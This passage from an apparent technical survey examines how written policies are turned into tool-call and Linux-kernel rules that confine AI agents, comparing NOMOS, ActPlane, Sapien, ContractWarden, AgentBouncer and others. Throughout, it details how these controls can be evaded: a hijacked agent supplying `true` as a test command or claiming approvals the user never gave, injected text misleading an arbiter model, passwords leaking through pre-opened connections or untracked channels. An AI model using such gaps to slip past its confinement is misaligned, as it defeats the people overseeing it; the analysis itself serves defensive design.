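A translated rule can also be impossible to satisfy. Yu and colleagues studied such rules with their own system, NOMOS, which turns a written policy into a filter on an agent's tool calls. They used the policies of two simulated customer-service desks, an airline's and a retailer's, from a benchmark called τ²-bench. NOMOS works in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy document into clauses and records where each came from.
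2. EXTRACT has a model map each clause to candidate rules. The model can only choose a condition from a fixed list and name the tools to block while the condition holds. It runs five times.
3. RESOLVE checks each candidate without a model, repairing or rejecting those that can't work. A majority vote then drops candidates that appeared in too few of the five runs.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the remaining rules, each with its source clause and a record of every repair and rejection.

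The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation by looking up their account, using either their email or their name and postcode. The model translated this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform authentication, so no customer could be authenticated.

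The repair is simple set arithmetic. Let T be the set of tools that a rule blocks and E the set of tools that can lift the block. RESOLVE replaces T with

T \ E

which is T without the members of E. The two lookup tools become available, and everything else stays blocked until one of them succeeds. RESOLVE knows what belongs in E because a person has prepared a table of which tools lift which conditions. A second table lists the arguments that each condition depends on. The checks for other defects work in much the same way, by comparing names in the rule with the tables and the published descriptions of the tools.

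| Structural defect | Example | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would lift the block | Authentication needed in order to authenticate | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | Customer approval needed to look up a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | A travel-insurance condition on the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
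| No available tool can lift the block | Authentication required where no tool performs it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools, and nothing narrows it down | A condition for one action applied to every tool | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. To test the effect of the checks, Yu and colleagues also accepted every rule in a separate set of candidates without checking them. In that set, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 resulting retail rules could not function.

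A stronger model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Of the 91 candidates it produced for the airline, six depended on an argument that the tool lacked. It also wrote an authentication rule that would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools.

A mismatched argument can also leave a rule with no effect. In separate tests on simulated attacks, a rule against unknown recipients depended on an argument called `recipient`. The model attached the rule to an email tool whose argument was called `recipients`, and to Slack tools that had no such argument. The rule compiled but never refused anything. Of 105 attacks on a simulated Slack workspace, 15 succeeded, all through gaps of this kind.

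NOMOS could repair these rules automatically by switching to a broader condition that refuses any recipient, channel or web address the user hasn't named. None of the 105 attacks then succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3 per cent of ordinary Slack tasks, down from 57.1 per cent. Many of those tasks involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading messages. The repaired rules still didn't do what their clauses called for.

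For customer service, Yu and colleagues evaluated the finished rules using a separate set written by hand. With NOMOS, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer.

These rates depend partly on how one reads the policies. Both require the customer's confirmation before a change, and the main figures assume that each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rates without NOMOS are lower, at 36.8 and 13.6 per cent, and NOMOS reduces them to 2.6 and 5.3 per cent. The airline agent also made fewer changes under NOMOS, 116 instead of 353, though it completed more of its tasks.

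### Wrong rules that look sound

RESOLVE can show that a rule could work, but it has no information about what the clause means. Yu and colleagues found several rules that passed every structural check and were still wrong.

One compiled rule was too broad. The airline's policy bars passengers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change cabins. The rule blocked the tool that handles both kinds of change, so the agent could not sell an upgrade that the policy allows. The hand-written reference rule contained the same mistake, so comparing the two rule sets could not reveal it. The mistake was discovered when another model reviewed the refused calls against the full policy.

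Another compiled rule checked too little. The written policy for a travel assistant allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. In one test, the user asked the agent to send an email, and the rule then let an attacker's hidden instruction add a hotel booking to the calendar.

A third rule reversed the policy it was meant to enforce. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed RESOLVE's checks because the condition and the tool existed and the arguments matched.

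Yu and colleagues found the backwards telecom rule by replaying recorded conversations. They took runs in which an agent without any rules had completed its task, and counted how many of the agent's calls each new rule would have refused. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. They could therefore remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the line-restoring tool.

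Replay works well for detecting a rule that blocks nearly everything. The threshold for flagging a rule was blocking 90 per cent of a tool's calls. Replay missed the basic economy rule, which stayed below that threshold because few recorded passengers wanted that kind of change. Replaying successful runs also can't detect a rule that is too permissive, because such a rule blocks too few calls to be flagged.

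Checking existing rules can't reveal missing ones. The compiler produced candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retailer's. Some of the other sections may have contained nothing to enforce, but 21 of the retailer's 40 remaining violations broke two clauses that had never become rules. A coverage check would be the natural way to look for such clauses.

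Finally, RESOLVE checks for deadlocks one rule at a time. If two rules each block the tool that lifts the other's block, both pass the check, but neither block can be lifted. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair themselves, and it loaded without an error or warning.

### What changes for a kernel

All of these systems produce access-control rules or rules for tool calls. None of them writes kernel rules, which are harder in several ways.

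A tool call has a name and labelled arguments. `cancel_reservation` always means the same thing, and the benchmark publishes the complete list of tools. But a kernel check receives a program's path and a list of text arguments, and there is no complete list of the programs that can create a commit or run a project's tests. The checks in RESOLVE depend on such a list, so using the same method for kernel rules would require building one for each project.

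A deadlock like the authentication one can also occur here. Suppose a model translates the rule about tests into a check that refuses all writes to the project folder until the tests pass. Many test programs write compiled code or temporary files to that folder. Those tests would fail because they can't write, so the folder would stay locked. To predict this, a checker would need to know every file the test program accesses. It is probably easier to run the tests once and record their system calls, which amounts to applying the replay method to the kernel.

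Back-translation is also less reliable when a rule's meaning depends on how the kernel works. For example, the policy "Data read from .env must not reach the network" might become a kernel rule that translates back to "A process that has read .env may not open a network connection." This doesn't cover connections that were already open when the process read the file, and a model comparing the two sentences might miss the gap. A better template would list the operations the rule doesn't cover.

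The most direct evidence on kernel rules comes from ActPlane, whose language Zheng and colleagues designed for agents to write. A language model translated all 607 policies that their study had classed as enforceable at kernel hooks, and every translation compiled within two attempts. This compares well with the other systems, though ActPlane's language is small, so there are fewer ways to write an invalid rule.

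The evidence that the rules are correct is weaker. Language models did most of the checking, and the human review covered a sample of 100, too few to rule out an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent. An error can go unnoticed in a rule that compiles and looks right. The published rule about tests, for example, appears to let the agent commit after testing a single package.

Translation is hardest when the kernel has to track earlier events. Zheng and colleagues found that 95 per cent of policies about several events can't be turned into rules without knowledge of the project or task, compared with 58 per cent of those about file contents. A model given only the policy sentence lacks details such as the test command, so it may write a rule with the wrong command, and compiling the rule won't reveal the mistake.

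## Supplying task context and deciding who may change a rule

Before a kernel can enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", somebody has to specify the command that runs the suite. The agent is often best placed to do this, because it has read the project's files and the user's request. But the rule is there to restrain the agent, and an agent hijacked by a hidden instruction could name `true` as the test command. This standard program does nothing and exits with code zero, so every commit would go through.

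The same problem arises with "Do not update dependencies without approval," another rule from Zheng and colleagues' study of instruction files. The user gives approval in the conversation, which the kernel can't read. If the agent tells the kernel about approvals, it can also report one that the user never gave. If nobody tells the kernel, it has to refuse every update or allow them all.

Four recent systems divide this work differently. ActPlane lets the agent add rules while it works. Sapien (Tiffany and colleagues) has a separate model write the policy before the agent starts. ContractWarden (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final decision to a person. AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel, 2026) has a model judge each operation as the agent's tools attempt it.

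| System | Who proposes a rule | Who authorises it | Text an attacker might influence | What an error does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, for rules added during a task | The agent | A kernel check that inherited rules stay intact | Everything the agent reads | The agent's own rule may be useless, but inherited rules still hold |
| Sapien | A separate model | Nobody else | None by design, apart from sources the user has delegated to | The policy blocks the task or permits an attack |
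| ContractWarden | A model | A person | Whatever the model reads about the task and the files | The kernel enforces a wrong choice until someone changes it, and a process that has already lost network access doesn't get it back |
| AgentBouncer | A model, for each operation | The same model | The task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason | One operation gets the wrong verdict, which may apply again later in the run |

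### Rules that an agent can add but not weaken

In ActPlane, a rule's authority depends on when it was loaded. A privileged process loads the enforcement engine and an initial set of rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't change either. This is true whether a person or a model wrote those rules. Rules that the agent adds later have less authority.

Every process belongs to a policy domain, which covers a process and its descendants. A domain inherits all the rules of its parent and can add its own:

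policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

D is the domain, and local(D) is the set of rules added there. Suppose a company loads the `.env` rule before a coding agent starts. The agent launches a sub-agent to update the documentation and adds a rule that this sub-agent may write only to the `docs` folder. Both rules apply to the sub-agent. If the agent launches another sub-agent in a separate domain, the `.env` rule applies to it but the `docs` rule doesn't.

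Adding rules to ActPlane is mostly safe. It allows any operation that no rule stops, so an extra rule can't by itself allow anything new. The agent submits each change in compiled form to a checker inside the kernel. The checker accepts the change only if it introduces new labels, attaches new rules or narrows a rule's scope, and leaves inherited rules, labels and effects as they were. The agent therefore can't turn an inherited `block` into a `notify`.

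Exceptions need an extra check. For example, a company rule might stop any process that has read customer data from uploading files unless the process carries the label `REVIEWED`. An agent that could give itself this label could bypass the rule without changing it. The checker therefore has to reject changes that create labels satisfying an inherited `unless` condition.

Whoever wrote a rule can disable it and clear its labels within their own domain and the domains below it, which lets an agent undo its own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels when too many build up. Taken literally, this conflicts with their principle that labels pass from a process to its children. It would also let an agent read `.env` and hand the password to an unlabeled subprocess, so an implementation would have to allow this only for someone with authority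 over the label.

The hierarchy protects inherited rules but can't check whether a new rule is effective. If the agent adds the tests rule with `true`, which always succeeds, as the test command, the checker should accept it as one more restriction. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim safety guarantees only for rules loaded before the agent starts. They treat the agent's own rules as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. A team that wants the tests rule to withstand a hijacked agent has to work out the test command before the agent starts.

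Another option is to have a different agent write the rules. In a trial on 21 coding tasks, a policy agent read each task description and wrote the initial rules. It then submitted 110 changes during the work, or about five per task, mainly to refine the rules for the sub-agent doing the coding. This only partly separates the two jobs, because the policy agent based its changes on feedback from the run. An attacker who could influence that feedback could also make the policy agent's later rules worse.

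### A policy writer that sees only the request

In Sapien, a generator model writes the policy before the agent starts and receives nothing from the run. It takes the user's request and the documentation of the available tools, drafts a policy with an explanation, checks the draft against a list of common faults, and writes the final version. Tiffany and colleagues rely on this separation to keep hidden instructions from reaching the generator, and don't assume that it could resist them.

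An obvious objection is that this is circular, since people want a policy because they can't rely on a language model to behave, yet another language model writes it. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the generator has two advantages over the agent. An attacker can't reach it, because it reads no web pages, emails or files. It also has a small, well-defined job, whereas an agent takes many steps and can drift from its goal. They compare this with a conventional program that works out from its command line which privileges it needs, gives up the rest, and only then opens data from the network.

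This is a good defense against attacks through web pages and emails, but it depends on the request and the documentation being trustworthy, and they aren't always. Joos and Pradel note that some requests to coding agents come from automated systems that copy in a bug report and its comments, which a stranger may have written. They also tested tools that did more than their descriptions promised, such as a patch checker that secretly deleted a system file. Sapien relies on tools behaving as documented, so a policy that permitted the patch checker would also permit the deletion.

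Isolation also does little to prevent honest misreadings of a request. In Sapien's tests, the same model wrote the policy and carried out the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old branches" of a project, and the model takes this to include branches with unfinished work. The policy will probably permit their deletion, and the agent will probably delete them. Using different models for the two jobs might catch some of these errors, but not those that both models make.

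Because the generator is isolated, it has to guess about things it can't look up. In one test, it wrote a check using the name in the request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the name in the database was "London Luxury". In another, a check rejected an update to a "standing order" for rent because the system had stored the order as a single payment. Sometimes the generator left out a tool that the agent needed for reading information.

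The generator can't reliably write the tests rule without knowing the project's test command, which appears in neither a request to "fix the login bug" nor the documentation for a command-line tool. It could allow commits after any successful command, but that would make the rule worthless. It could also guess `npm test`, but if the project is written in Go, the agent will never be able to commit.

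Sapien can give the generator more context during the task, when it fills the holes in the policies. For instance, if the agent fetches the user's TODO list, the generator receives that page, so the isolation no longer holds. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated to the page, much as if they had pasted it into the request. Anyone who can edit the list could add a harmful task openly, without needing to hide an instruction.

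The argument is convincing for a private list that only the user can edit. It's weaker for a page with public comments, because the user meant to delegate to the list's owner, not to everyone who can post there. A hole could also fetch the test command from a project's README, but then anyone who can edit the README could change the rule.

### A person with the final word

In ContractWarden, a person first declares a set of assets, which are the files and folders that need protection. For each task, a model proposes one of three settings for every asset, and the person makes the final choice. The result is a contract:

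Γ_τ : R → {allow, deny, no_egress}

R is the set of declared assets, and the contract Γ_τ gives each of them one setting for the task τ. `allow` adds no restriction, and `deny` refuses access. `no_egress` lets a process read the asset but stops it from using the network afterwards. The model can propose a contract but can't put it into force. A privileged program must verify that the contract covers every declared asset exactly once before letting the task begin.

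The natural choice for `.env` is `no_egress`, which gives a usable version of the first running rule. ContractWarden has no setting for the tests rule, since none of its three settings depends on whether a program has succeeded. Removing `no_egress` from a file while a task is running lifts the restriction for later reads. But a process that has already read the file doesn't regain network access, and Cui and colleagues deliberately provide no ordinary way to restore it during the task.

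The person can correct a wrong setting that the model proposes, but if the person chooses the wrong setting, the kernel will enforce it. Cui and colleagues say they trust the person's decision but don't claim that people always classify assets correctly. Assets that nobody declared have no protection, so the agent could access a forgotten copy called `.env.old`.

Their experiments tested the kernel's enforcement and speed, excluding the time people need to decide. They don't show whether people choose well, which matters a great deal because the system relies on human judgement.

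Many people worry that users will approve requests out of habit. Anthropic observed that Claude Code's users paid less attention over time, which supports this worry, though the evidence is one company's description of its own product. The users approved 93 per cent of requests, but that alone doesn't show habit, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. Paying attention isn't always enough, since the employee in Anthropic's credentials exercise didn't realise what the prompt would do.

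People should be less likely to approve requests out of habit with ContractWarden than with a system that interrupts them at every command, because ContractWarden asks its questions before the task and only about assets that somebody thought worth listing. But it asks them again for every new task. One of the speed tests used 14 assets. A developer who started ten such tasks a day would have to confirm 140 settings, each with a suggested answer already filled in, and would probably read the last ones less carefully than the first.

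Tiffany and colleagues try to avoid these questions. When Sapien refuses a tool call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else without interrupting the user. They suggest a separate confirmation step for serious actions, such as a large bank transfer, even when the policy permits them. This seems a better use of people's attention, because they are more likely to think carefully about a rare question about a large payment than about frequent questions about folders.

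### Judging each operation as it happens

AgentBouncer waits until a tool attempts an operation before deciding whether to allow it. The kernel pauses system calls that use files, launch programs, manage processes or open connections, and passes them to a separate program for a decision. This program can look up a file's name, which an ordinary seccomp filter can't do, but it has to guard against a process changing the name after the check. Network traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the program also has the full address and content of an upload.

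A model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter, then receives the operation, the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. It judges how necessary and how safe the operation is. It should refuse an unsafe operation however necessary it seems, and allow a safe one that the task clearly needs. In other cases, the less obvious the need, the more certain the arbiter must be that the operation is safe.

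The same operation can therefore get different verdicts in different tasks. For example, `.bashrc` contains commands that run whenever a user opens a shell, which makes it a good place to hide malicious code. The agent has good reason to edit this file if the user asked it to add a folder to the list where the shell looks for programs, but not if the user asked for a better README.

A model is too slow to judge every operation. An ordinary coding task produced an average of 28,167 operations that needed a verdict. Judging them all at 3.3 seconds each would have taken the arbiter more than 25 hours and cost about $13. AgentBouncer therefore starts with 60 fixed permissions for routine operations, such as running system programs and reading shared libraries, and these settled almost 97 per cent of cases. Stored verdicts from earlier in the run settled nearly all the rest, which left the arbiter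 about eight operations to judge per task.

| | Without AgentBouncer | With AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (340 attempts) | 99.4% | 10.6% |
| Coding tasks completed, with no attack | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Average time per task, with no attack | 60 seconds | 108 seconds |

The extra model calls cost $0.0036 per task, an increase of 38 per cent. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one operation in 3.4 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of harmless calls failed as a result. Many programs carry on after a refusal. For example, `ls`, which lists files, prints the owners' ID numbers if it can't look up their names.

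Joos and Pradel also removed the arbiter and refused everything the fixed permissions didn't cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2 per cent of its tasks, mostly because it couldn't write to the project's files. The comparison exaggerates the arbiter's value, since a fixed policy designed to work alone would let a coding agent edit code. Still, the result shows how little an agent can do when the rules don't depend on its task.

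The arbiter can again be misled by the text it reads. AgentBouncer withholds tool output from it, where hidden instructions often arrive, but an attacker can still influence the task description and the agent's stated reason. Attacks that planted text in the task description succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for other attacks. Most of the successful attacks consisted of steps that look harmless in isolation, such as reading a configuration file. Five of 20 attacks involving `.bashrc` also succeeded, because the arbiter could see that a program was trying to write to the file but not what it would write.

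Withholding tool output also removes evidence needed to apply some rules. If the arbiter had to decide whether the agent may commit, it could read the agent's claim that the tests passed, but not the test results. In practice, the decision might never reach the arbiter, because the fixed permissions already treat system programs as trusted, and these would normally include `git`.

Stored verdicts can apply a mistake to later operations. In one run, the arbiter allowed a harmless read in `/sys`, a folder of kernel settings, and extended the permission to the whole folder. A malicious tool later read another setting there without a new check. Overly broad stored permissions explained only 2 of the 36 successful attacks. A stored permission to run a script also remains valid if an attacker rewrites the script, although AgentBouncer still checks any new operations the script attempts.

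### Matching kernel events to a purpose

AgentBouncer gets the agent's purpose from the harness, which has to report every tool call. AgentSight, the monitoring tool in the report's first example, doesn't need the harness to report anything. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic, so it can read the messages to and from the model as plain text. At the same time, it records kernel events from the agent's process and its descendants.

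AgentSight then has to work out which message led to which event. It uses three clues:

- The process that acted descends from the agent.
- The event came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears among the arguments of the system call.

A second model analyses the combined record and explains anything suspicious. In the README attack, it flagged sending `/etc/passwd` to an outside server as inconsistent with the goal of building the project. In another case, it identified that an agent was stuck repeating a web search with the wrong arguments. Zheng and colleagues report these as case studies, so they don't give a rate of missed attacks or false alarms. Monitoring slowed three test tasks by an average of 2.9 per cent.

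The clues can fail. For example, an agent might write a script in the afternoon and have the system's scheduler run it at midnight. The script would run long after the model's reply, and its process would descend from the scheduler instead of the agent. The second model is also open to attack, because the record it reads can contain the attacker's text.

AgentSight only observes, so a warning may come after the damage. Joos and Pradel found a similar problem when they tested AgentSentinel, a monitor that kills a process after judging one of its actions unsafe. In 24 of the 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process only after the attack had had its full effect. A process can delete a file with a single system call, and killing the process afterwards doesn't restore the file.

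Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose to settle the purpose before a tool starts. Their system evaluates the planned tool call and computes a list of the file paths, network addresses and name lookups that the tool may use. It installs the list in the kernel, where it applies to the tool and every process the tool starts. They write the permitted operations for a tool call t as

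Allow(t) = SemanticEval(t, S_max, M_t, taint)

S_max is the most that the agent may ever do, and M_t is the tool's declaration of what it needs. "Taint" labels record whether the information behind the call came from a trusted source. SemanticEval is the evaluation, which uses fixed rules and can call on a language model or a person in unclear cases.

Zou and colleagues claim that no process started by the tool can make a system call outside Allow(t), however malicious the tool's code, and that this closes the gap between an agent's intentions and its system calls. If SemanticEval mistakenly puts an attacker's server on the list, the kernel lets the tool upload files to that server, and the first claim still holds because the upload is inside Allow(t). The guarantee covers how the kernel applies the list, but the list's match with anyone's intention depends on SemanticEval, which has to interpret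 the task just as the generator in Sapien and the arbiter in AgentBouncer do.

Zou and colleagues concede part of this. They write that wrong labels can lead to lists that are too permissive, and that an attacker could craft text to confuse the labelling. Their main protection against over-generous permissions is to combine several sources and keep only what all of them allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

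The three sets are the permissions granted by the tool's or agent's developer, by the operator who runs it, and by the system in the current context. A careless operator can't give an agent more than the developer allowed. But a permission that all three have reason to grant, such as access to a popular code-hosting site, stays on the list even when the task doesn't need it. If any of the three leaves out a permission the task needs, the tool fails.

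A list can also permit a leak even when every entry on it is justified. In the first section's example, `./build.sh` loads `.env` for its settings and downloads a library from a package server, so an accurate list has to include both. The library's installation script could then read the passwords in `.env` and send them to the package server, and if that server accepts uploads, an attacker may be able to collect them there. The list doesn't make access to the server depend on whether the process has read `.env`. ActPlane's labels and ContractWarden's `no_egress` setting do, and neither requires knowing what the build script is for.

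Zou and colleagues argue for their design but report no experiments, so nobody knows how often such lists would be too generous or too strict. Good lists would probably be hard to compute, judging by AgentBouncer's figures. Even with 60 general permissions, an ordinary coding task led to about eight operations that needed fresh judgement. AgentBouncer could examine each actual operation when making those judgements, whereas AgentKernel would have to predict them before the tool ran.

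## Compiling formal rules into kernel checks

The `.env` rule now has a formal version, and someone has decided which file and destinations it covers. The kernel can't apply it yet because it doesn't interpret policy languages. It runs small programs that compare numbers at fixed hooks. A compiler has to replace the names in the rule with the numbers the kernel uses, choose the hooks, and work out what the kernel must store between operations. Other software has to load the result before the agent starts and explain refusals afterwards. A rule that was correct as text can lose part of its meaning at any of these steps.

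### From names to kernel objects

People refer to a file by its path, but the kernel identifies it by its inode number and the number of the device that stores it. One file can have several paths, and the same path can lead to different files at different times.

*A Practical, Lightweight, and Flexible Confinement Framework in eBPF* (Findlay, 2021) describes two early systems for restricting programs with eBPF, BPFBox and BPFContain. BPFBox looks up each path when it loads a policy and keeps only the device and inode numbers. An attacker who swaps a permitted file for a link to a forbidden one still can't reach the forbidden file, because the hook finds a different inode. A file that doesn't exist yet has no inode to look up, so BPFBox gives a program full access to any file the program creates in a folder it may write to. It does this through a temporary rule that lasts until the process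 exits or switches to another policy.

Cui and colleagues' ContractWarden, in which a person confirms a setting for each protected file, uses the same kind of key. It creates a key for each item already inside a protected folder. When a program opens a file that appeared later, the kernel checks the folder containing it, then the folder above, and so on for up to 32 levels. A new file too deep for this search has no protection, but the task still goes ahead. ContractWarden rejects any contract that needs more than 4,096 keys, and the task doesn't start.

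Editing a file can also stop a rule from applying to it. Many editors save by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. Suppose a developer changes a password in `.env` this way while an agent is working. The path now leads to a new inode, and a rule stored under the old inode number probably no longer applies. A rule that compares path names would match the new file, but it could miss the old one if that file still exists under another name.

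Even the same pattern can cover different files on different operating systems. According to the docs.rs documentation for *landstrip 0.17.24*, a sandboxing tool, on one system patterns that forbid writing also protect matching files that appear after the sandbox starts. On macOS they protect only files that existed at the start, and on Windows they have no effect.

Host names also have to be translated, because the kernel's network hooks receive only addresses. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents' code that looks up each approved name once, at startup, and keeps the resulting address for the whole run. An attacker then can't redirect an approved name to another server partway through. But if the service moves to a new address during a long task, the agent will probably lose access to it. A more dangerous error occurs when several services share an address, because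 a rule that allows one of them allows them all.

Command names are the least reliable to match, because a different program can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ActPlane's rule about tests misses commits by any program other than `git`, though the kernel could still observe that program's file writes and connections. A rule forbidding writes to the project's `.git` folder, where `git` keeps the history, would catch commits by any program. But it would also block much more than commits, because `git` writes there for other operations too, such as downloading a colleague's work.

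### Choosing where to check

A formal permission such as `Read` corresponds to many system calls. In ClawLess, Lu and colleagues use a table that maps reading a file to `read`, `mmap` (which makes a file's contents available in a process's memory) and `sendfile`, among others. `sendfile` copies data from a file directly to another file or a socket, so it needs permission to read the source and write to the destination. If the table omits a relevant call, a program could use that call to get around the policy. Lu and colleagues think a comprehensive table is feasible because the system-call interface is now very stable.

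LSM hooks reduce this problem because system calls that do the same thing often pass through one hook, but the compiler's author still has to know the exceptions. ContractWarden checks outgoing data at both the socket-send hook and a file hook, because a program can also send data by calling `write` on a socket. BPFContain used 46 LSM hooks and still needed one attachment to an ordinary kernel function to stop a container from changing its namespaces.

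The choice of hook also determines what the kernel can do about a violation. An eBPF program at an LSM hook can refuse an operation before it happens. A program at a tracepoint, a fixed place where the kernel reports events to monitoring programs, can only observe the operation or act afterwards. ActPlane therefore uses LSM hooks for `block` rules and tracepoints for observation and for `kill` rules.

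For the tests rule, `kill` is probably fast enough, because the forbidden operation is launching `git` and the kernel ends that process before it has done its work. `kill` comes too late to prevent a deletion, but `block` leaves the process running and able to try something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest `block` for an agent that has picked the wrong folder and `kill` for a compromised agent writing outside its sandbox. BPFContain refuses most forbidden operations and kills the process only for severe violations, such as an attempt to load code into the kernel.

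### Turning conditions into bits

ActPlane's compiler produces a table of fixed size that the eBPF program reads directly. The names of the rules and the reasons for them stay outside the kernel, since the check doesn't need them. Each source in a policy has one bit in a 64-bit number, and every tracked process, file and network endpoint has such a number to record its labels. Let L be the labels present, R the labels that a rule requires, and F the labels that rule it out. The label part of the rule is satisfied when

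(L AND R) = R and (L AND F) = 0

The AND here is bitwise, so it keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. The kernel can evaluate this in a few instructions, without searching a log of earlier events.

Conditions on the order of events also become stored state. The simplest encoding of the tests rule would use one bit, g. The kernel would set g to 1 when `go test` exits with code zero, reset it to 0 when a process writes to a Go file, and block `git commit` whenever g is 0. ActPlane gets the exit code from a tracepoint in the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which process runs next, so a crashed test run doesn't count as a pass.

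The one-bit version has a timing fault. If the agent edits a file while the tests are running, the kernel resets g, then sets it to 1 again when the tests finish. The kernel then allows the commit even though the tests may have used the old code. A better encoding would also record when the tests started and allow the commit only if no edit came after that.

Kernel programs normally reserve space for their state in advance, which limits how large a policy can be. ActPlane supports 64 labels and 128 rules at a time. Zheng and colleagues consider 128 rules enough because the largest project in their study had 66 policies. The margin may be smaller than it looks, since their 607 translated policies came to 1,283 rule lines, about two per policy.

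ContractWarden also uses 64 bits, but each bit stands for a task instead of a source of information. The state of a process or file is a pair ⟨L, E⟩, in which L records the tasks that may have influenced it, and E is a single bit that bars it from the network. ContractWarden combines two states by

⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ OR L₂, E₁ OR E₂⟩

where OR gives a 1 wherever either number has a 1. The entry for each protected file lists the tasks that may not open it and the tasks that lose network access after reading it, so two tasks can have different settings for the same file.

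If a process in the second task reads a file written by the first, the process acquires the first task's bit and becomes subject to that task's prohibitions as well. It may then be unable to open a file that its own contract allows.

The bits are also hard to reuse. When a task ends, its bit may remain on files that it wrote, so a new task with the same bit could inherit restrictions from the old one. Cui and colleagues see three safe options: tag each reuse of a bit with a generation number, track every object that still carries the bit, or never reuse it. Under the last option, a developer who started ten tasks a day would run out of bits within a week.

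Both systems keep their labels in the kernel's memory, so a restart would clear them. If a process copies the password from `.env` into a log file and the machine then restarts, another process could upload the log without carrying a label.

### Loading the rules in time

An eBPF program at an LSM hook runs for every process on the machine, including the many unrelated to the agent. BPFBox therefore starts each check by looking for a record of the process, and allows the operation if it finds none. This default is sensible for the user's own programs, but if the agent starts a moment before the system registers it, the agent is unrestricted until then and can open a connection.

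ContractWarden prevents this with a start gate:

1. A launcher creates the process that will run the agent's task and blocks it before any untrusted code runs.
2. The launcher obtains a handle that refers to this process only. An ordinary process number would be less safe, because Linux reuses these numbers.
3. It sends the handle and the contract to a privileged service, which checks them, installs the rules, attaches the task's state to the process and reads that state back.
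4. If everything matches, the launcher opens the gate and the task begins.

If any step fails, the process stays blocked and the service undoes its changes. ActPlane and Sandlock also apply their restrictions before the agent's code starts.

The loaded rules also need protection from the agent. A program with enough privileges could use `bpf`, the system call for managing eBPF programs, to remove the checks or edit their tables. BPFBox blocks this call for every program it confines. ContractWarden assumes the task has no administrator privileges.

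Changing rules during a task creates a smaller version of the timing problem. ContractWarden may have to update many keys for one change, and a process can make a request when only some of them have been updated. Cui and colleagues propose preparing a complete second copy of the table and then switching to it with a single write.

### The `.env` rule in bits

Suppose an ActPlane policy assigns the label 10 to everything the agent starts and 01 to `.env`. The network rule requires 01, so it applies to any process whose last bit is 1.

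| Event | Calculation | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts process A | | A: 10 |
| A reads `.env` | 10 OR 01 = 11 | A: 11 |
| A starts process B | B inherits A's labels | B: 11 |
| B writes to `build.log` | 00 OR 11 = 11 | `build.log`: 11 |
| B tries to open a connection | 11 AND 01 = 01 | The rule applies, and the kernel refuses |

B never opened `.env`, but it started with a copy of A's labels. The kernel would also refuse an unrelated process that had read `build.log`. If B loaded a different program, the kernel would still refuse it, because B would keep its labels.

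If the order changes, A opens a connection while its label is still 10, and the kernel allows it because the last bit is 0. A then reads `.env`, and its label becomes 11. When A sends the password over the open connection, the kernel doesn't check the label again.

To close this gap, the kernel has to check each time a process sends data. ContractWarden runs a check when a process creates a socket, connects, or sends data. The send check also covers messages that need no connection, such as ordinary name lookups. The version of ActPlane that Cui and colleagues tested had no send check, which is consistent with its grammar having no "send" operation.

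Files can have the same weakness. Cui and colleagues list the hook for opening a file as the place where ContractWarden passes labels between processes and regular files. If it doesn't also pass labels at each write, a process could open `build.log`, read `.env`, and then write the password into the log without the log getting a label. The remedy would be similar. The kernel would update the file's label at every write instead of only when a process opens the file.

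ContractWarden also carries labels along with data only through regular files, pipes and some local sockets, so a password sent through any other channel loses its label.

### Harmless data and a label that stays

Process A now has the label 11. It finishes with the passwords and reads the project's public README, whose label is 00. OR can add bits but never remove them, so 11 OR 00 gives 11 and A's label doesn't change. If A then tries to download the manual for a library, the kernel blocks the request, even though it contains nothing from `.env`.

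The label can then spread through the project. If A corrects a spelling mistake in the README, the README acquires the label, and so does the next process that reads it. Cui and colleagues treat permission to write as actual influence, so A may label a file just by opening it for writing, even if it writes nothing. After an hour's work, a fair number of harmless files could carry the password's label even though none of them contains the password.

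The harness can lose its connection to the model in the same way. If the agent runs `cat .env` to print the file, the `cat` process acquires the label and sends its output to the harness through a pipe. If the kernel tracks the harness too, the harness acquires the label when it reads from the pipe and can no longer reach a model on a remote server. ActPlane's language lets the policy exempt the model provider's address. ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations, so its users would have to keep the harness outside the restriction or accept that reading the file ends the session.

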